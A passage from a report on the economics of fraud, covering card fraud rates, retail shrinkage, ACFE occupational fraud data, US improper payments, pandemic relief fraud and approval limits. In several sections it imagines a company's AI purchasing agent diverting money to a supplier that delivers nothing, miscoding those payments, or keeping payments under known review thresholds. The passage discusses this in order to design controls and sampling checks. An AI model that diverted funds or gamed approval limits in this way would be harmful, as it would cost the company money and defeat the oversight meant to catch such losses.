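| $100,000 | $550,000 | $650,000 | $450,000 |
| $200,000 | $350,000 | $550,000 | $200,000 |
| $300,000 | $270,000 | $570,000 | $80,000 |
| $400,000 | $240,000 | $640,000 | $30,000 |

The company should stop spending at $200,000, because the next $100,000 would prevent only $80,000 of losses. It then accepts a loss of $350,000 a year, or 3.5 cents per $100 of purchases. The total saved can mislead, because spending $400,000 would prevent $760,000 of losses even though the second $200,000 would prevent only $110,000.

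The argument comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker looked for the law enforcement policy that minimises the combined cost of crimes, police and courts, and punishments. That policy normally leaves some crime, because catching the last few offenders would cost more than the harm they do.

In *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie applies the same reasoning to businesses that accept card payments. He imagines a new director of fraud who must propose a target to the chief executive. A target of zero would be as silly as a marketing budget of zero, because the checks that stop thieves also annoy honest customers. For example, an online shop that insisted on meeting every customer in person would have little fraud but would make very few sales.

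McKenzie also explains why some businesses tolerate much more fraud than others. Suppose a software company sells a $100 subscription that costs it $10 to provide. It earns $90 from an honest order and loses $10 on a fraudulent one, so it breaks even on a group of doubtful orders if nine in ten are fraudulent. A shop that buys a games console for $90 and sells it for $100 earns $10 from an honest order and loses $90 on a fraudulent one, so it breaks even if one in ten is fraudulent. In this simple case, which ignores any penalties the card networks charge, the highest tolerable share of fraud equals the profit margin.

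Looser checks on payments by the example company's purchasing department save staff time and get supplies to people sooner, but they do not bring in customers. Those benefits are usually worth less than a sale, so a company has less reason to be lenient with an AI agent that buys things for it than with a stranger who wants to buy from it.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

The table is correct only if the company knows how much it loses. If it discovers only half of its losses, the third $100,000 it spends appears to save $80,000 but actually saves $160,000, and the company stops spending too early. The error is largest for the losses that are hardest to detect. A controller who bases her budget on discovered fraud will therefore spend the most on the kinds that are easiest to detect.

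It also assumes that losses stay the same while the company adjusts its spending. In Becker's model, by contrast, people commit fewer crimes when they expect to be caught. But a business that takes last year's loss as fixed may find that thieves have changed their methods. Criminals in Britain have done so, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. After banks introduced one-time passcodes for online card payments, criminals began tricking customers into revealing them. The average loss per case of card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 3.78 million, so total losses barely changed.

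In the United States, fraud losses on debit and prepaid cards issued by banks with more than $10 billion in assets rose from 7.8 cents per $100 of payments in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025).

The same figures also show that the party choosing the level of prevention may not bear the loss. The banks' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3% over those twelve years. Multiplying each share by the total rate gives bank losses of about 4.7 cents per $100 in 2011 and 5.0 cents in 2023, so nearly all of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders. A bank that considered only its own losses would have seen little reason to spend more, although the total rate had more than doubled. Online purchases, which are easier to defraud, also became much more common, so the increase does not prove that the banks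 neglected prevention. McKenzie sees a role for regulation where businesses can "spend other people's risk budgets".

Even a correct argument for tolerating some fraud does not show that the present amount is right. In a later Bits about Money essay, *Fraud Investigation is Believing Your Lying Eyes*, McKenzie warned that fraud "will eat you alive" without at least minimally competent defences. The introduction to *Picking Uncle Sam's pockets, with Jetson Leder-Luis*, a Complex Systems podcast episode about government health spending, says that the best amount of fraud is above zero but suggests that fairly ordinary work could still prevent tens of billions of dollars of fraud. A manager who calls a loss "accepted" should therefore be able to say which preventive measure she rejected and what it would have cost.

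### Card fraud

Card fraud is the best measured of these losses because its victims report it. Cardholders who see a strange payment on their statement have good reason to call the bank, since British victims almost always get their money back, and the consumer group Which? tells them to call immediately. The bank then has a date, an amount and a merchant for each reported case, and can add up the losses.

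The widest count comes from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys card companies and banks. According to its *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), fraud cost the industry $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, on card payments and cash withdrawals of $51.92 trillion. That is 6.43 cents per $100, down slightly from 6.58 cents in 2023. The United States accounted for 26.31% of the volume but 41.87% of the losses, which implies about 10 cents per $100 there and 5 cents in the rest of the world.

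In Europe, the European Banking Authority (2025), jointly with the European Central Bank, reports a much lower rate of about 0.002%. But that figure covers all kinds of payments, including bank transfers, and a few very large transfers between companies can be worth more than millions of card purchases.

| Source | Payments covered | Year | Fraud per 100 units of currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilson Report | Cards worldwide, including cash withdrawals | 2024 | 6.43 cents |
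| Federal Reserve | Debit and prepaid purchases, larger US banks | 2023 | 17.6 cents |
| UK Finance | UK-issued cards | 2025 | 5.7 pence |
| EBA | All payments in the European Economic Area | 2024 | about 0.2 cents |

The two American figures differ partly because the Federal Reserve leaves out credit cards and cash withdrawals. A single "card fraud rate" also obscures large differences between products. Fraud on prepaid cards came to $3.13 per $100, almost fifty times the 6.7 cents on the networks that traditionally use PINs.

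All of these rates count only fraud that succeeded. British banks stopped another £1.33 billion of attempted card fraud in 2025, more than twice the £594.9 million that criminals obtained. If the example company used 5.7 cents per $100 as a forecast for its AI agent, it would be assuming defences as good as a card network's, which include automatic screening of every payment and alert customers.

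### Stock that disappears

Retailers have a different problem, which they call *shrinkage*. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 packs of razor blades in a year and sells 900. It should have 100 left, but an employee counts 80. Shoplifters or staff may have taken the missing 20 packs, a supplier may have delivered too few, or a cashier may have scanned the wrong product. Nobody saw what happened, and people outside the shop have no reason to report it.

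An *unexplained loss* is known only as a gap between recorded and actual stock. The shop learns the size of the gap when it counts its stock, perhaps once or twice a year, but the count does not show the cause. Retailers can still accept such a loss in the economic sense by including it in their prices, but they cannot easily work out which preventive measure would reduce it.

The National Retail Federation, which represents US retailers, put average shrinkage (lost stock) at 1.6% of sales in 2022, about 25 times the worldwide rate for card fraud. The figure appeared in the last edition of the federation's long-running security survey, which it has since replaced with one on theft and violence. In late 2023 the federation withdrew a claim that organised crime caused nearly half of the industry's stock losses. Its members knew roughly how much stock was missing but could not tell from that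 total who had taken it.

Shrinkage includes damage and bookkeeping errors as well as theft, so comparing it directly with card fraud exaggerates the difference. Even so, businesses seem able to tolerate fairly large unexplained losses for years, as long as they stay close to what the businesses expect.

### Paying a supplier twice

Companies also lose money by overpaying honest suppliers. A clerk might pay an invoice twice because the supplier sent a second copy with a reminder. The company might also pay the old price after negotiating a lower one, or forget to claim a credit for returned goods.

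Some companies hire specialists to look for such mistakes in a *recovery audit*. The specialists search past payments for the same amount, supplier or invoice number, compare the prices with the contracts, and ask suppliers for statements of account. They usually keep a share of whatever they recover. If 0.1% of the example company's purchases were overpayments, it would lose $1 million a year. An auditor who recovered half of that and kept a quarter of the amount recovered would return $375,000. Published error rates often come from firms that sell these audits or the software for them. These firms benefit from high estimates, and their clients may have hired them because they already suspected a problem.

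Recovery works well for these errors because the supplier is genuine, can see in its own accounts that a customer has paid twice, and normally wants to keep the customer. Auditors also have something definite to look for, since two payments for one invoice look wrong whatever the goods were.

An honest supplier can also help expose fraud. In what UK Finance calls an invoice or mandate scam, a criminal persuades someone to send a payment meant for a real supplier to the criminal's account. The unpaid supplier will eventually ask for its money. These scams cost £41.3 million in the UK in 2025, the lowest figure since 2020. Losses from scams in which the criminal was the intended payee rose by 35% that year, to £437 million. Those scams leave no unpaid supplier to raise the alarm, and checking that the account name matches the payee does not help because the names match.

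### What fraud examiners report

Most research on employee theft relies on cases that someone has already investigated. The largest collection comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators. For *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the ACFE asked its members to describe frauds that people had committed against their own employers. It received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable. These came from 143 countries and territories and covered investigations between January 2024 and September 2025.

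The median loss was $104,000, and the middle half of the cases ranged from $22,000 to $600,000. One case in five cost $1 million or more, which raised the mean to $1,457,000 and makes it a poor description of a typical fraud, even though the ACFE limits the effect of the most extreme values.

The mean also combines losses with misstatements. When managers falsified the financial statements, the ACFE recorded the amount of the misstatement, since the actual losses were spread among many investors and lenders. Only 6% of the cases involved this kind of fraud, but they averaged $13.9 million, so they may account for as much as half of the overall mean. The figures for particular kinds of theft are more useful to a controller worried about money leaving the company.

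The closest kind is a *billing scheme*, in which an employee gets the company to pay for fictitious goods or services, inflated invoices or personal purchases. Billing schemes made up 21% of the cases and had a median loss of $90,000 over 14 months, or about $6,400 a month. At the example company, a $90,000 loss would be less than a quarter of the amount its external auditor treats as clearly trivial, and about 1% of her materiality threshold. Even a billing scheme at the 75th percentile, which cost $371,000, would fall below the clearly trivial amount.

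The typical fraud of any kind lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The third detected within six months had a median loss of $40,000, while the 5% that lasted more than five years had a median of $1,115,000. Some of this difference arises because a longer fraud gives the thief more time to steal. The median loss was also higher for frauds by owners and executives, at $475,000, than for those by ordinary employees, at $50,000. Owners and executives can override controls, and their frauds took almost three times as long to detect.

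Tips exposed 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. No other method, including the external audit, exposed more than 5%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third from customers and suppliers.

Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to discover the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Companies with hotlines probably have better controls in other respects too, so the hotline probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But hotlines are inexpensive, and the result is consistent with the large share of frauds discovered through tips.

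Even after discovering the loss, 56% of the organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. A duplicate payment to an honest supplier is much easier to recover.

### Frauds that never reach the examiner

The ACFE asked each examiner for the *largest* case they had investigated in the period, which pushes the loss figures up. If an examiner has investigated ten frauds, selected at random from all those that examiners see, there is an even chance that the largest is in the top 7% of all investigated frauds by size. Some examiners specialise in small or large cases, so the real effect may be weaker, but it could still be considerable. About 29% of the respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, and 41% had investigated five or fewer.

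Companies also don't call an investigator for every missing $500. Small thefts that managers handle themselves never enter the data, which raises the median further. Undiscovered frauds are missing too, but their effect is harder to guess because they may be small enough to escape attention or large and well hidden.

The effect on duration is clearer. Imagine that 100 frauds begin and that companies eventually discover 60 of them, half of those within a year. The median duration in a study of those 60 would be 12 months. But companies would have discovered only 30 of the original 100 by then, and would never discover 40. The 12-month median is how long the frauds that companies catch will typically have lasted. It does not mean that a company has an even chance of catching a new fraud within a year.

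The share of frauds revealed by tips also needs careful interpretation, because the 43% figure covers only discovered frauds. Tips may reveal very few of the frauds that leave no dissatisfied colleague or supplier. The ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not represent all occupational fraud.

Its entry rules also exclude the losses that matter most here, such as unexplained losses and money diverted by an AI agent that no employee had manipulated, however large the sum. The investigation had to be complete, the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible, and that person had to work for the organisation.

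### The claim that fraud takes 5% of revenue

The ACFE's best-known figure, that a typical organisation loses 5% of its revenue to fraud each year, is based on examiners' opinions rather than on these cases. The report presents it as an estimate by examiners, but others often drop that qualification. For example, the accounting firm Brady Ware wrote in its *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026) that organisations "lose 5% of their annual revenue to occupational fraud".

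For the example company, 5% of revenue would be $100 million a year, or 62.5% of its pre-tax profit. Losing that much would take about 960 frauds of the median size. If all of it went through purchasing, a tenth of the company's payments to suppliers would be stolen. A badly run company could lose 5%, but an average of 5% across all companies would make employee fraud about three times as costly as retail shrinkage from all causes.

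The estimate has hardly changed while the median loss in the cases collected alongside it has risen and fallen. It was 5% in the ACFE's *2020 Report to the Nations* (2020), when the median was $125,000, and 5% in the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), when the median was $145,000. It is still 5% now that the median is $104,000. A stable estimate could be correct, since the total amount of fraud doesn't depend only on the size of a typical case. But the cases cannot confirm it, because they don't include companies that had no fraud or frauds that nobody found.

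Fraud examiners know a lot about how fraud works, and they may well be right that most people underestimate it. They are less well placed to estimate an average across all organisations, because they spend their time at those that have been defrauded, so their estimates may be too high.

Other opinion surveys have produced quite different estimates. In 2025 TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that sells fraud-prevention services, asked 1,200 business leaders how much their companies lost to fraud. According to Financial IT's *Fraud Costs Businesses Nearly 8% of Their Equivalent Revenues Globally, TransUnion Reports* (2025), the average answer was 7.7% of revenue worldwide and 9.8% in the United States. The American figure was 46% higher than the year before, which implies an earlier figure of about 6.7%. Real losses rarely change that quickly across a whole economy. Estimates that depend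 this much on who is asked are a weak basis for a budget, although the two surveys may not have counted the same kinds of fraud.

The ACFE also applies its 5% to the world's economic output of $110.98 trillion and arrives at more than $5.5 trillion lost to fraud a year. But the 5% is a share of revenue, and total revenue is much larger than output because it counts some goods more than once. If a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $1 and the miller sells the flour for $2, their combined revenue is $3, but economic output is only $2, because the flour's price already includes the wheat. Applying the 5% to total revenue would therefore give a good deal more than $5.5 trillion, though that result would still be as uncertain as the 5% itself.

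### What an agent's diversions would resemble

Suppose the example company's AI agent pays $90,000 over a year to a supplier that delivers nothing, and the agent records the payments as office supplies. The payments have the form of a billing scheme, so the ACFE's cases give some idea of how large such a theft can get under ordinary controls. They are a less reliable guide to how long it would last.

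A software agent would not show many of the signs that give away a human thief. In 84% of the ACFE's cases, the perpetrator had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as refusing to take holidays or being unusually close to a supplier. Software takes no holidays and has no personal spending for colleagues to notice. But a company can keep a complete, searchable record of everything its agent orders, which it could never do with a clerk. This record can make up for the missing tips from colleagues only if someone checks it.

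Card fraud has the best data but is a poor comparison. An unauthorised card payment harms a cardholder who knows she did not make it. When the agent pays a supplier, the bank sees an authorised payment from the company's account, and the company's own records show an order for it. Duplicate payments are also a poor comparison, because a recovery audit depends on finding two payments for the same invoice, a wrong price or a supplier willing to admit it was overpaid.

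The agent's diversions would most resemble shrinkage. Nobody outside the company would lose anything, and the loss would exist only as a difference between what the company paid for and what it received. If the agent claimed to have bought goods for the warehouse, the next stock count could expose the gap. But nobody counts consulting hours or office supplies that employees have supposedly used up. For those purchases, the nearest substitute for a stock count would be a department's budget, provided that it left little room for extra spending.

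## Improper payments and pandemic relief fraud in government

US government agencies estimate every year how much they paid wrongly. For fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the estimate was $186 billion, but nobody has a list of the individual payments that make up that total.

### What counts as an improper payment

An *improper payment* is one that the government should not have made or that it made in the wrong amount, whether through fraud or error. The legal definition covers payments to ineligible people, duplicate payments, payments for goods that never arrived, and underpayments.

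The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, explains the types in *Transmittal of Appendix C to OMB Circular A-123* (Fairweather, 2021). The amounts in the table come from *Payment Integrity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

| Type | Fiscal 2025 | Example | Did the government lose money? |
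|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | $153.1 billion | A benefit for someone who earns too much to qualify | Yes, unless it recovers the money |
| Underpayment | $10.0 billion | A benefit that is too low | No |
| Technically improper | $8.4 billion | The right amount to the right person, without a legally required signature | No |
| Unknown | $14.3 billion | A payment with too few documents to judge | Possibly |

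Only the overpayments are clearly losses, so the title of GAO's blog post *$186 Billion Was Lost to Improper Payments Last Year* (2026) overstates the loss by up to $33 billion.

An overpayment is fraud if someone caused it on purpose. In one of OMB's examples, an applicant deliberately understates her income. In another, an applicant misunderstands the form and reports his own income instead of his household's. The government may lose the same amount in both cases. Agencies may classify an overpayment as fraud only after a court or similar body has ruled that it was fraud, so most suspected fraud never enters the official count.

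### How agencies estimate the total

An agency must assess each program that spends more than $10 million a year at least once every three years. If the program's improper and unknown payments are likely to exceed $100 million, or both $10 million and 1.5% of its spending, the agency must publish an estimate the following year.

The threshold for improper payments stops rising once a program spends more than about $6.7 billion, because the $100 million limit then applies. An auditor's materiality threshold would keep rising with size. For Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, $100 million is less than 0.02% of spending.

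Reviewers make the estimate from a random sample of payments. Suppose a program makes a million payments of $10,000 each, and reviewers find that 60 out of a sample of 1,000 were improper in full. They would estimate that 6% of spending, or $600 million, was improper, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. But they would have identified only 60 of roughly 60,000 improper payments. Quadrupling the sample would halve the margin of error but still leave more than 99% of the improper payments unidentified.

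The estimate also misses some fraud. According to GAO's *Fraud Risk Management* (2024), the reviews check whether the required documents are present but are not designed to identify forgeries. A fraudulent claim with a complete file can therefore count as proper, just as it might pass an auditor's test.

An agency that has to publish estimates of improper payments must also report an improper payment rate below 10% for each program. In fiscal 2024, this rule applied to 14 of the 24 largest agencies, and nine of them had at least one program above the limit. The limit does not depend on the dollar amount, so Medicaid met it in 2025 with a rate of 6.1%, which came to $37.4 billion.

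An agency that exceeds the limit must submit further reports and plans, and the requirements grow if it fails for several years. GAO found that agencies with rates above 10% for years in a row had not always sent Congress the required reports. Officials argued that posting the information on a public website was enough, but GAO disagreed.

The government does not expect every program to eliminate improper payments. Agencies must set targets and either show improvement or reach a "tolerable" rate. The CFO Council's *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021), a guide from the agencies' finance chiefs, says that this rate can include errors an agency has no power to prevent and errors that would cost more to prevent than they cost the government. Businesses accept some losses for the same reason, but an agency has to prove that its rate is justified.

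### The 2025 figures

The $186 billion total for fiscal year 2025 covers 64 programs at 15 agencies. These programs spent about $4.5 trillion, according to *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits. About 4.1% of that spending was improper or unknown, and 3.4% was overpaid. OMB reported overall rates of 5.42% for 2009 and 3.53% for 2013, but the programs in the total change from year to year, so comparing these rates does not reliably show whether controls have improved.

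CRFB also says that the totals include the full amount of each improper payment, even when only part of it was wrong. If so, the real loss would be much smaller than the $153 billion of overpayments. OMB's guidance suggests that only the incorrect part is counted, because it divides spending into amounts paid properly and improperly, and defines an overpayment as the excess that an agency could in theory recover.

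The total rose by $24 billion from 2024, mainly because some programs reported estimates after not doing so the year before. Four such programs added $16.2 billion, although one of them, Social Security's disability insurance, had previously been part of a larger program's estimate. Medicaid's improper payments rose by $6.3 billion as the program returned to its normal eligibility checks after the pandemic and made more errors in applying them.

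Since 2003, agencies have reported about $3 trillion of improper payments, without adjusting for inflation. The yearly total peaked at $281 billion in 2021.

Nineteen programs had rates of at least 10%, and GAO lists six above 25%:

- Shuttered Venue Operators Grants, which helped theatres and music venues during the pandemic: 68.9%
- the Emergency Conservation Program, run by the Department of Agriculture: 55.5%
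- the Earned Income Tax Credit, for workers with low incomes: 32.7%
- the tax credit for health insurance premiums: 31.6%
- the American Opportunity Tax Credit, for students: 30.7%
- a group of rental housing programs: 26.4%

The programs with the highest improper payment rates do not always have the largest improper payments in dollars. Medicare, the health program for older people, and Medicaid together account for half of the $186 billion in improper payments, though the rates for their largest parts are only 6% to 7%.

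The total also leaves out Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, a welfare program that spent about $16.5 billion in 2025, because the federal government cannot require states to supply the necessary data. For fiscal 2023, agencies failed to report estimates for nine programs susceptible to significant improper payments, according to GAO. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside agencies, have called some published estimates unreliable.

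GAO has treated improper payments as a material weakness or deficiency in its audits of the government's accounts since fiscal 1997. A listed company in that position would receive an adverse opinion on its controls every year. The government has continued to make payments and report the weakness throughout this period.

### GAO's estimate of fraud

In 2024, GAO estimated that the government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from fiscal 2018 to 2022. That is about 3% to 7% of what the government committed to spend in an average year. The estimate excludes fraud on revenue, such as false claims for tax credits.

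The estimate for fraud is higher than the one for improper payments, even though all fraud is improper. The two are not comparable because the fraud estimate covers the whole government, not only the programs that report improper payments, and includes an allowance for fraud that looks like a proper payment.

GAO collected data from the inspectors general of 12 agencies that account for about 90% of federal spending commitments. It divided fraud into cases decided by a court or other official body, cases detected but not proved, and undetected cases. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the number and size of frauds from ranges that the analysts consider plausible. Ninety percent of the simulated totals fell between $233 billion and $521 billion.

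There are no data on undetected fraud, so GAO tried several assumptions about how it relates to detected fraud, and the results depend heavily on them. Agencies reported only $4.4 billion to $7.3 billion a year of fraud that courts had confirmed. The bottom of GAO's range is more than thirty times the highest confirmed figure. The confirmed figures are certainly too low, since they leave out settlements. The Department of Defense reported none for 2021, although its inspector general had reported at least $1.1 billion.

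OMB agreed that agencies need better data on fraud but thought GAO's estimate implausible. According to GAO, OMB objected that the estimate came from a simulation rather than an analysis of each program, and that GAO had not shown which programs and assumptions it used. OMB also argued that large parts of the budget, such as interest on the national debt, carry little or no risk of fraud, so the estimate would require an improbably high fraud rate in the rest.

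The government committed about $8 trillion a year in this period. If half of that were almost free of fraud (an invented share), the upper end of GAO's range, $521 billion, would be 13% of the other half. That is similar to the rate GAO found in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, which were unusually easy to steal. GAO replied that the upper end describes high-risk conditions like those of the pandemic, and that nobody should apply its percentages to particular programs. This answers only part of the objection, because on the same assumption even the lower end would mean that fraudsters took about 6% of the spending at risk in a relatively safe year.

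GAO also said that its range was in line with other studies, but those studies offer limited support. One of them, the ACFE's figure of 5% of revenue, is the opinion of fraud examiners. A British government estimate of 0.5% to 5% and a University of Portsmouth average of 6.4% both combine fraud with error. GAO makes a good case that there is far more fraud than has been confirmed, but its support for the exact range is much weaker.

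### Pandemic relief

In spring 2020, the government skipped some verification to get money to people and businesses within weeks. The CARES Act, the main relief law, created a benefit for people who did not qualify for ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed. Applicants could certify their own eligibility, at first without proof of earlier work. The law also initially barred the Small Business Administration (SBA) from requiring tax returns from applicants for its COVID-19 disaster loans.

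The SBA ran the disaster loans and the Paycheck Protection Program, in which banks made loans that the government would forgive if businesses met conditions such as spending enough of the money on wages. Together the programs paid out about $1.2 trillion. According to its inspector general, the SBA "weakened or removed the controls" it needed to keep fraudsters out.

| Program | Estimate by | Fraud or likely fraud | Share of spending |
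|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, April 2020 to May 2023 | GAO | $100 billion to $135 billion | 11% to 15% |
| SBA loans and grants | SBA's inspector general | over $200 billion | at least 17% |
| SBA loans and grants | SBA | about $36 billion | 3% |

GAO based its estimate for unemployment insurance on a statistical sample and included an allowance for undetected fraud. The Department of Labor's inspector general had earlier identified $45.6 billion in potentially fraudulent payments, but only in certain high-risk categories.

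The two SBA estimates differ by a factor of more than five. The inspector general, Hannibal "Mike" Ware, told Congress that his office based its estimate on its investigations, earlier reports and data analysis (Ware, 2023). His staff searched for patterns seen in fraud cases and flagged 4.5 million of 22.1 million loans and grants (SBA OIG, 2023). Of the office's $200 billion estimate, about $136 billion was in disaster loans and $64 billion in the Paycheck Protection Program, according to MeriTalk.

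The agency replied in SBA (2023) that a suspicious pattern is only a reason to look further. Its staff had done more than 3 million reviews of suspicious files and concluded that about $36 billion was likely fraudulent. They predicted that the inspector general would find many false alarms too.

The SBA was defending its own management of the programs, while a large estimate makes an inspector general's work look more important. The SBA is right that flags are not proof of fraud, but a reviewer can also clear a false application whose documents look convincing. Thoroughly investigating a random sample of all the loans, flagged or not, would measure the fraud better than either method.

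The dispute over the amount of fraud also affects how successful the recovery looks. According to SBA OIG, the authorities had seized or received back nearly $30 billion by June 2023. That is about 15% of SBA OIG's fraud estimate but 83% of the SBA's. Some of the returned money may have come from honest borrowers.

Later work has not resolved the disagreement. *SBA OIG Urges SBA to Investigate $200 Billion of COVID-19 Fraud* (Coleman, 2025) reports that the inspector general repeated the $200 billion estimate in a March 2025 white paper. For fiscal 2025, the SBA itself reported an improper payment rate of 19.2% for forgiven Paycheck Protection loans. That is close to the inspector general's 17%, but it includes errors and missing documents as well as fraud, and it covers only one part of the programs.

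Officials call this approach "pay and chase", because the government pays first and tries to recover bad payments later. It can be reasonable in an emergency. A business that waits three months for a loan may close, and the government may never undo that harm, whereas it can try to recover stolen money. But recovery is slow. By mid-2023 the inspector general had opened just over 1,000 investigations, or about one for every 4,500 flagged loans and grants.

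The need for speed is also a weak excuse for skipping quick checks. Successful applicants for SBA loans used nearly 70,000 suspect Social Security numbers, according to Good Morning America's account of an official report. Checking a number against government records should be much quicker than examining a company's accounts.

Even simple checks can take years to establish. In March 2022, GAO asked Congress to give the Treasury's payment-screening system permanent access to the Social Security Administration's full death records. The President signed the necessary law in February 2026. Nine of the ten measures GAO proposed at the time are still pending, including one that would treat every new program paying more than $100 million a year as susceptible to improper payments from the start.

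### How far this applies to a company

The federal figures show that an organisation can know for decades that it is losing money without finding most of the improper payments. It can estimate the total by sampling, but investigating every payment would cost too much or delay money that people need.

A company has several advantages over government in preventing improper payments. If 4.1% of the example company's purchases were improper, the cost could be as much as $41 million a year, about a quarter of its pre-tax profit. Its owners would have a strong reason to demand an explanation if they learned of it. Department heads also have limited budgets, so money wasted on one supplier can't be spent on something else they want. Medicare and Medicaid generally have to pay for everyone who qualifies, and a false claim does not use up a manager's budget in the same way.

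A company can also choose its suppliers and check whether their goods arrive, whereas a benefits agency has to pay anyone who qualifies and often depends on facts that only the applicant knows, such as who lives in her household.

The company's smaller number of payments may matter most. Suppose 4% of the AI agent's 20,000 payments are bad. At the hypothetical $15 per review, the company could check a random sample of 400 for $6,000. It would expect to find 16 bad payments and could estimate that the agent misdirects between $1 million and $3 million a year. It could then review the other 19,600 payments for $294,000 and expect to find almost $2 million more in bad payments. A company that knows the total can therefore go on to find the individual payments, if the reviewer recognises them.

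These advantages shrink when the loss is small. If only 20 of the agent's payments are bad, worth $50,000 in all, the sample of 400 will probably contain none of them, so the company won't learn how much it lost or which payments were bad. A loss of that size would also have little visible effect on profit or on a large department's budget.

Much larger sums can also go unnoticed in a large program. GAO cites media reports that an alleged fraud ring may have overbilled Medicare by more than $2 billion over about two years for unnecessary medical equipment. That is roughly 0.2% of what the main part of Medicare spends. The same share of the example company's purchases would be about $2 million a year, which could also go unnoticed if spread across many departments.

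Unlike the government, the company has no legal duty to sample its payments and publish an error rate, so it may have no estimate of its losses. Inspectors general told GAO that programs in which applicants certify their own eligibility tend to have much more fraud than programs that verify it. An AI agent that orders goods and then records their delivery is certifying its own purchases in much the same way, so the company might look there first for losses.

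## Approval limits and payments that pass without review

A company usually checks its small payments least. At the example company, 6,000 of the AI agent's 20,000 payments go out without anyone reviewing them first. These payments average $200, so reviewing each one would seem to cost more than it saves, but together they total $1.2 million a year.

### Four kinds of limit

Most organisations let senior staff approve larger purchases than junior staff. At the example company, a clerk might be allowed to approve purchases of up to $1,000, a department manager up to $25,000 and the chief financial officer up to $1 million. Each of these amounts is an *approval limit*, the most that a person or system may commit without approval from someone more senior.

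The US government also ties its purchasing rules to the size of the purchase. An employee can make the smallest purchases, called micro-purchases, without asking several suppliers for quotes if the price seems reasonable. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) raised the usual ceiling for them from $10,000 to $15,000 in October 2025. Simplified buying procedures generally apply up to $350,000. The approvals an agency needs to buy without full competition change at $900,000, $20 million and, for most agencies, $90 million.

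An approval limit applies to one payment at a time, so organisations often combine it with other limits. The amounts in the table are invented.

| Limit | Example for the agent's small payments | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $250 without review | The number of payments |
| Cumulative | $120,000 a month in total | Who receives the money |
| Frequency | 30 payments per working day | The size of each payment |
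| Merchant or payee | Approved office suppliers only | The amount, and whether anything arrives |

With only the $250 limit, the agent could make all 20,000 of its yearly payments without review and spend $5 million. Adding the frequency limit reduces that to about $1.9 million over 250 working days. The cumulative limit, which caps total spending over a period, reduces it to $1.44 million. The frequency limit is still useful because it would stop a faulty program from placing the same order hundreds of times overnight.

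### When a review pays for itself

Suppose that reviewing an employee's expense claim costs $5 and that 2% of claims are wholly improper. If the reviewer recognises every improper claim, reviewing a claim saves an average of 2% of its amount. The review breaks even when that saving equals its cost:

break-even amount = cost of a review / share of improper claims = $5 / 0.02 = $250

The company loses money by reviewing claims below $250. If the reviewer catches only half of the improper ones, the break-even amount doubles to $500. At the $15 per review used in earlier examples, it would be $750.

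If the same figures hold for the agent's 6,000 small payments, reviewing them all would cost $30,000 and prevent $24,000 of losses, so the company saves $6,000 a year by letting them pass. That is very little in return for leaving $1.2 million unreviewed, and the saving disappears if the improper share rises from 2% to 2.5%.

The 2% rate may well rise, because it comes from claims made before anyone knew about the limit. Once employees learn that nobody reviews claims below $250, some may submit more false ones. An AI agent may also know the limit if it is in the agent's instructions. If 10% of the small payments became improper, the break-even amount would fall to $50 and the company would lose $120,000 a year. The company might also keep assuming the rate is 2%, since it no longer reviews the payments that would show the increase.

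A cheap remedy is to review a random sample of 300 of the 6,000 payments, which would cost $1,500. The company would expect to find about six improper payments if the rate were still 2%, and about 30 if it had risen to 10%.

The rule also considers each payment separately. Suppose the agent pays $200 a week to a supplier that delivers nothing. Each payment is below the limit, so none would be reviewed under the rule. But a reviewer who catches the first payment can stop the other 51 that year, so the review may save $10,400 rather than $200. At $5 per review, checking each new supplier would be worthwhile even if only one in 2,000 were like this. Someone could also exploit the same flaw by splitting a large payment into several small ones. A controller can reduce the problem by reviewing every new supplier once, however small its payments, and then tracking the total paid to it.

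### What $1.2 million without review means

The $1.2 million is the amount the company pays before anyone has checked it. It is not a forecast of losses, since most of the payments are presumably for things that somebody wanted. These payments make up 30% of the agent's payments by number but only 2.4% of its spending. The $1.2 million is 15% of the external auditor's $8 million materiality threshold and three times her clearly trivial amount.

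Department budgets and the yearly audit still provide some check on these payments afterwards, but the external auditor's sample of 384 dollars from all purchases has only a 37% chance of including any dollar from this group.

The company should keep a list of the payments it approves automatically, because an internal auditor who samples directly from that list is much more likely to find improper ones. If 250 of the 6,000 payments were improper, worth $50,000 in total, a random sample of 60 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. At $15 per review, the sample would cost $900.

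### Federal purchase cards

No independent figures seem to exist on how many automatically approved expenses at private companies are improper. The best evidence on small purchases comes from the US government, which gives employees payment cards for them. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the program.

An official still reviews these purchases after the employee makes them. The U.S. Code's *Management of Purchase Cards* requires every cardholder to have a separate approving official, and both must compare the monthly statement with the receipts.

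GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) tested a random sample of purchases above $50 made between July 2005 and June 2006. Auditors checked whether someone had authorised each purchase and whether someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. Any signature or initials on a delivery note were enough to pass the second test.

| Test | Failure rate, all purchases above $50 | Failure rate, purchases above $2,500 |
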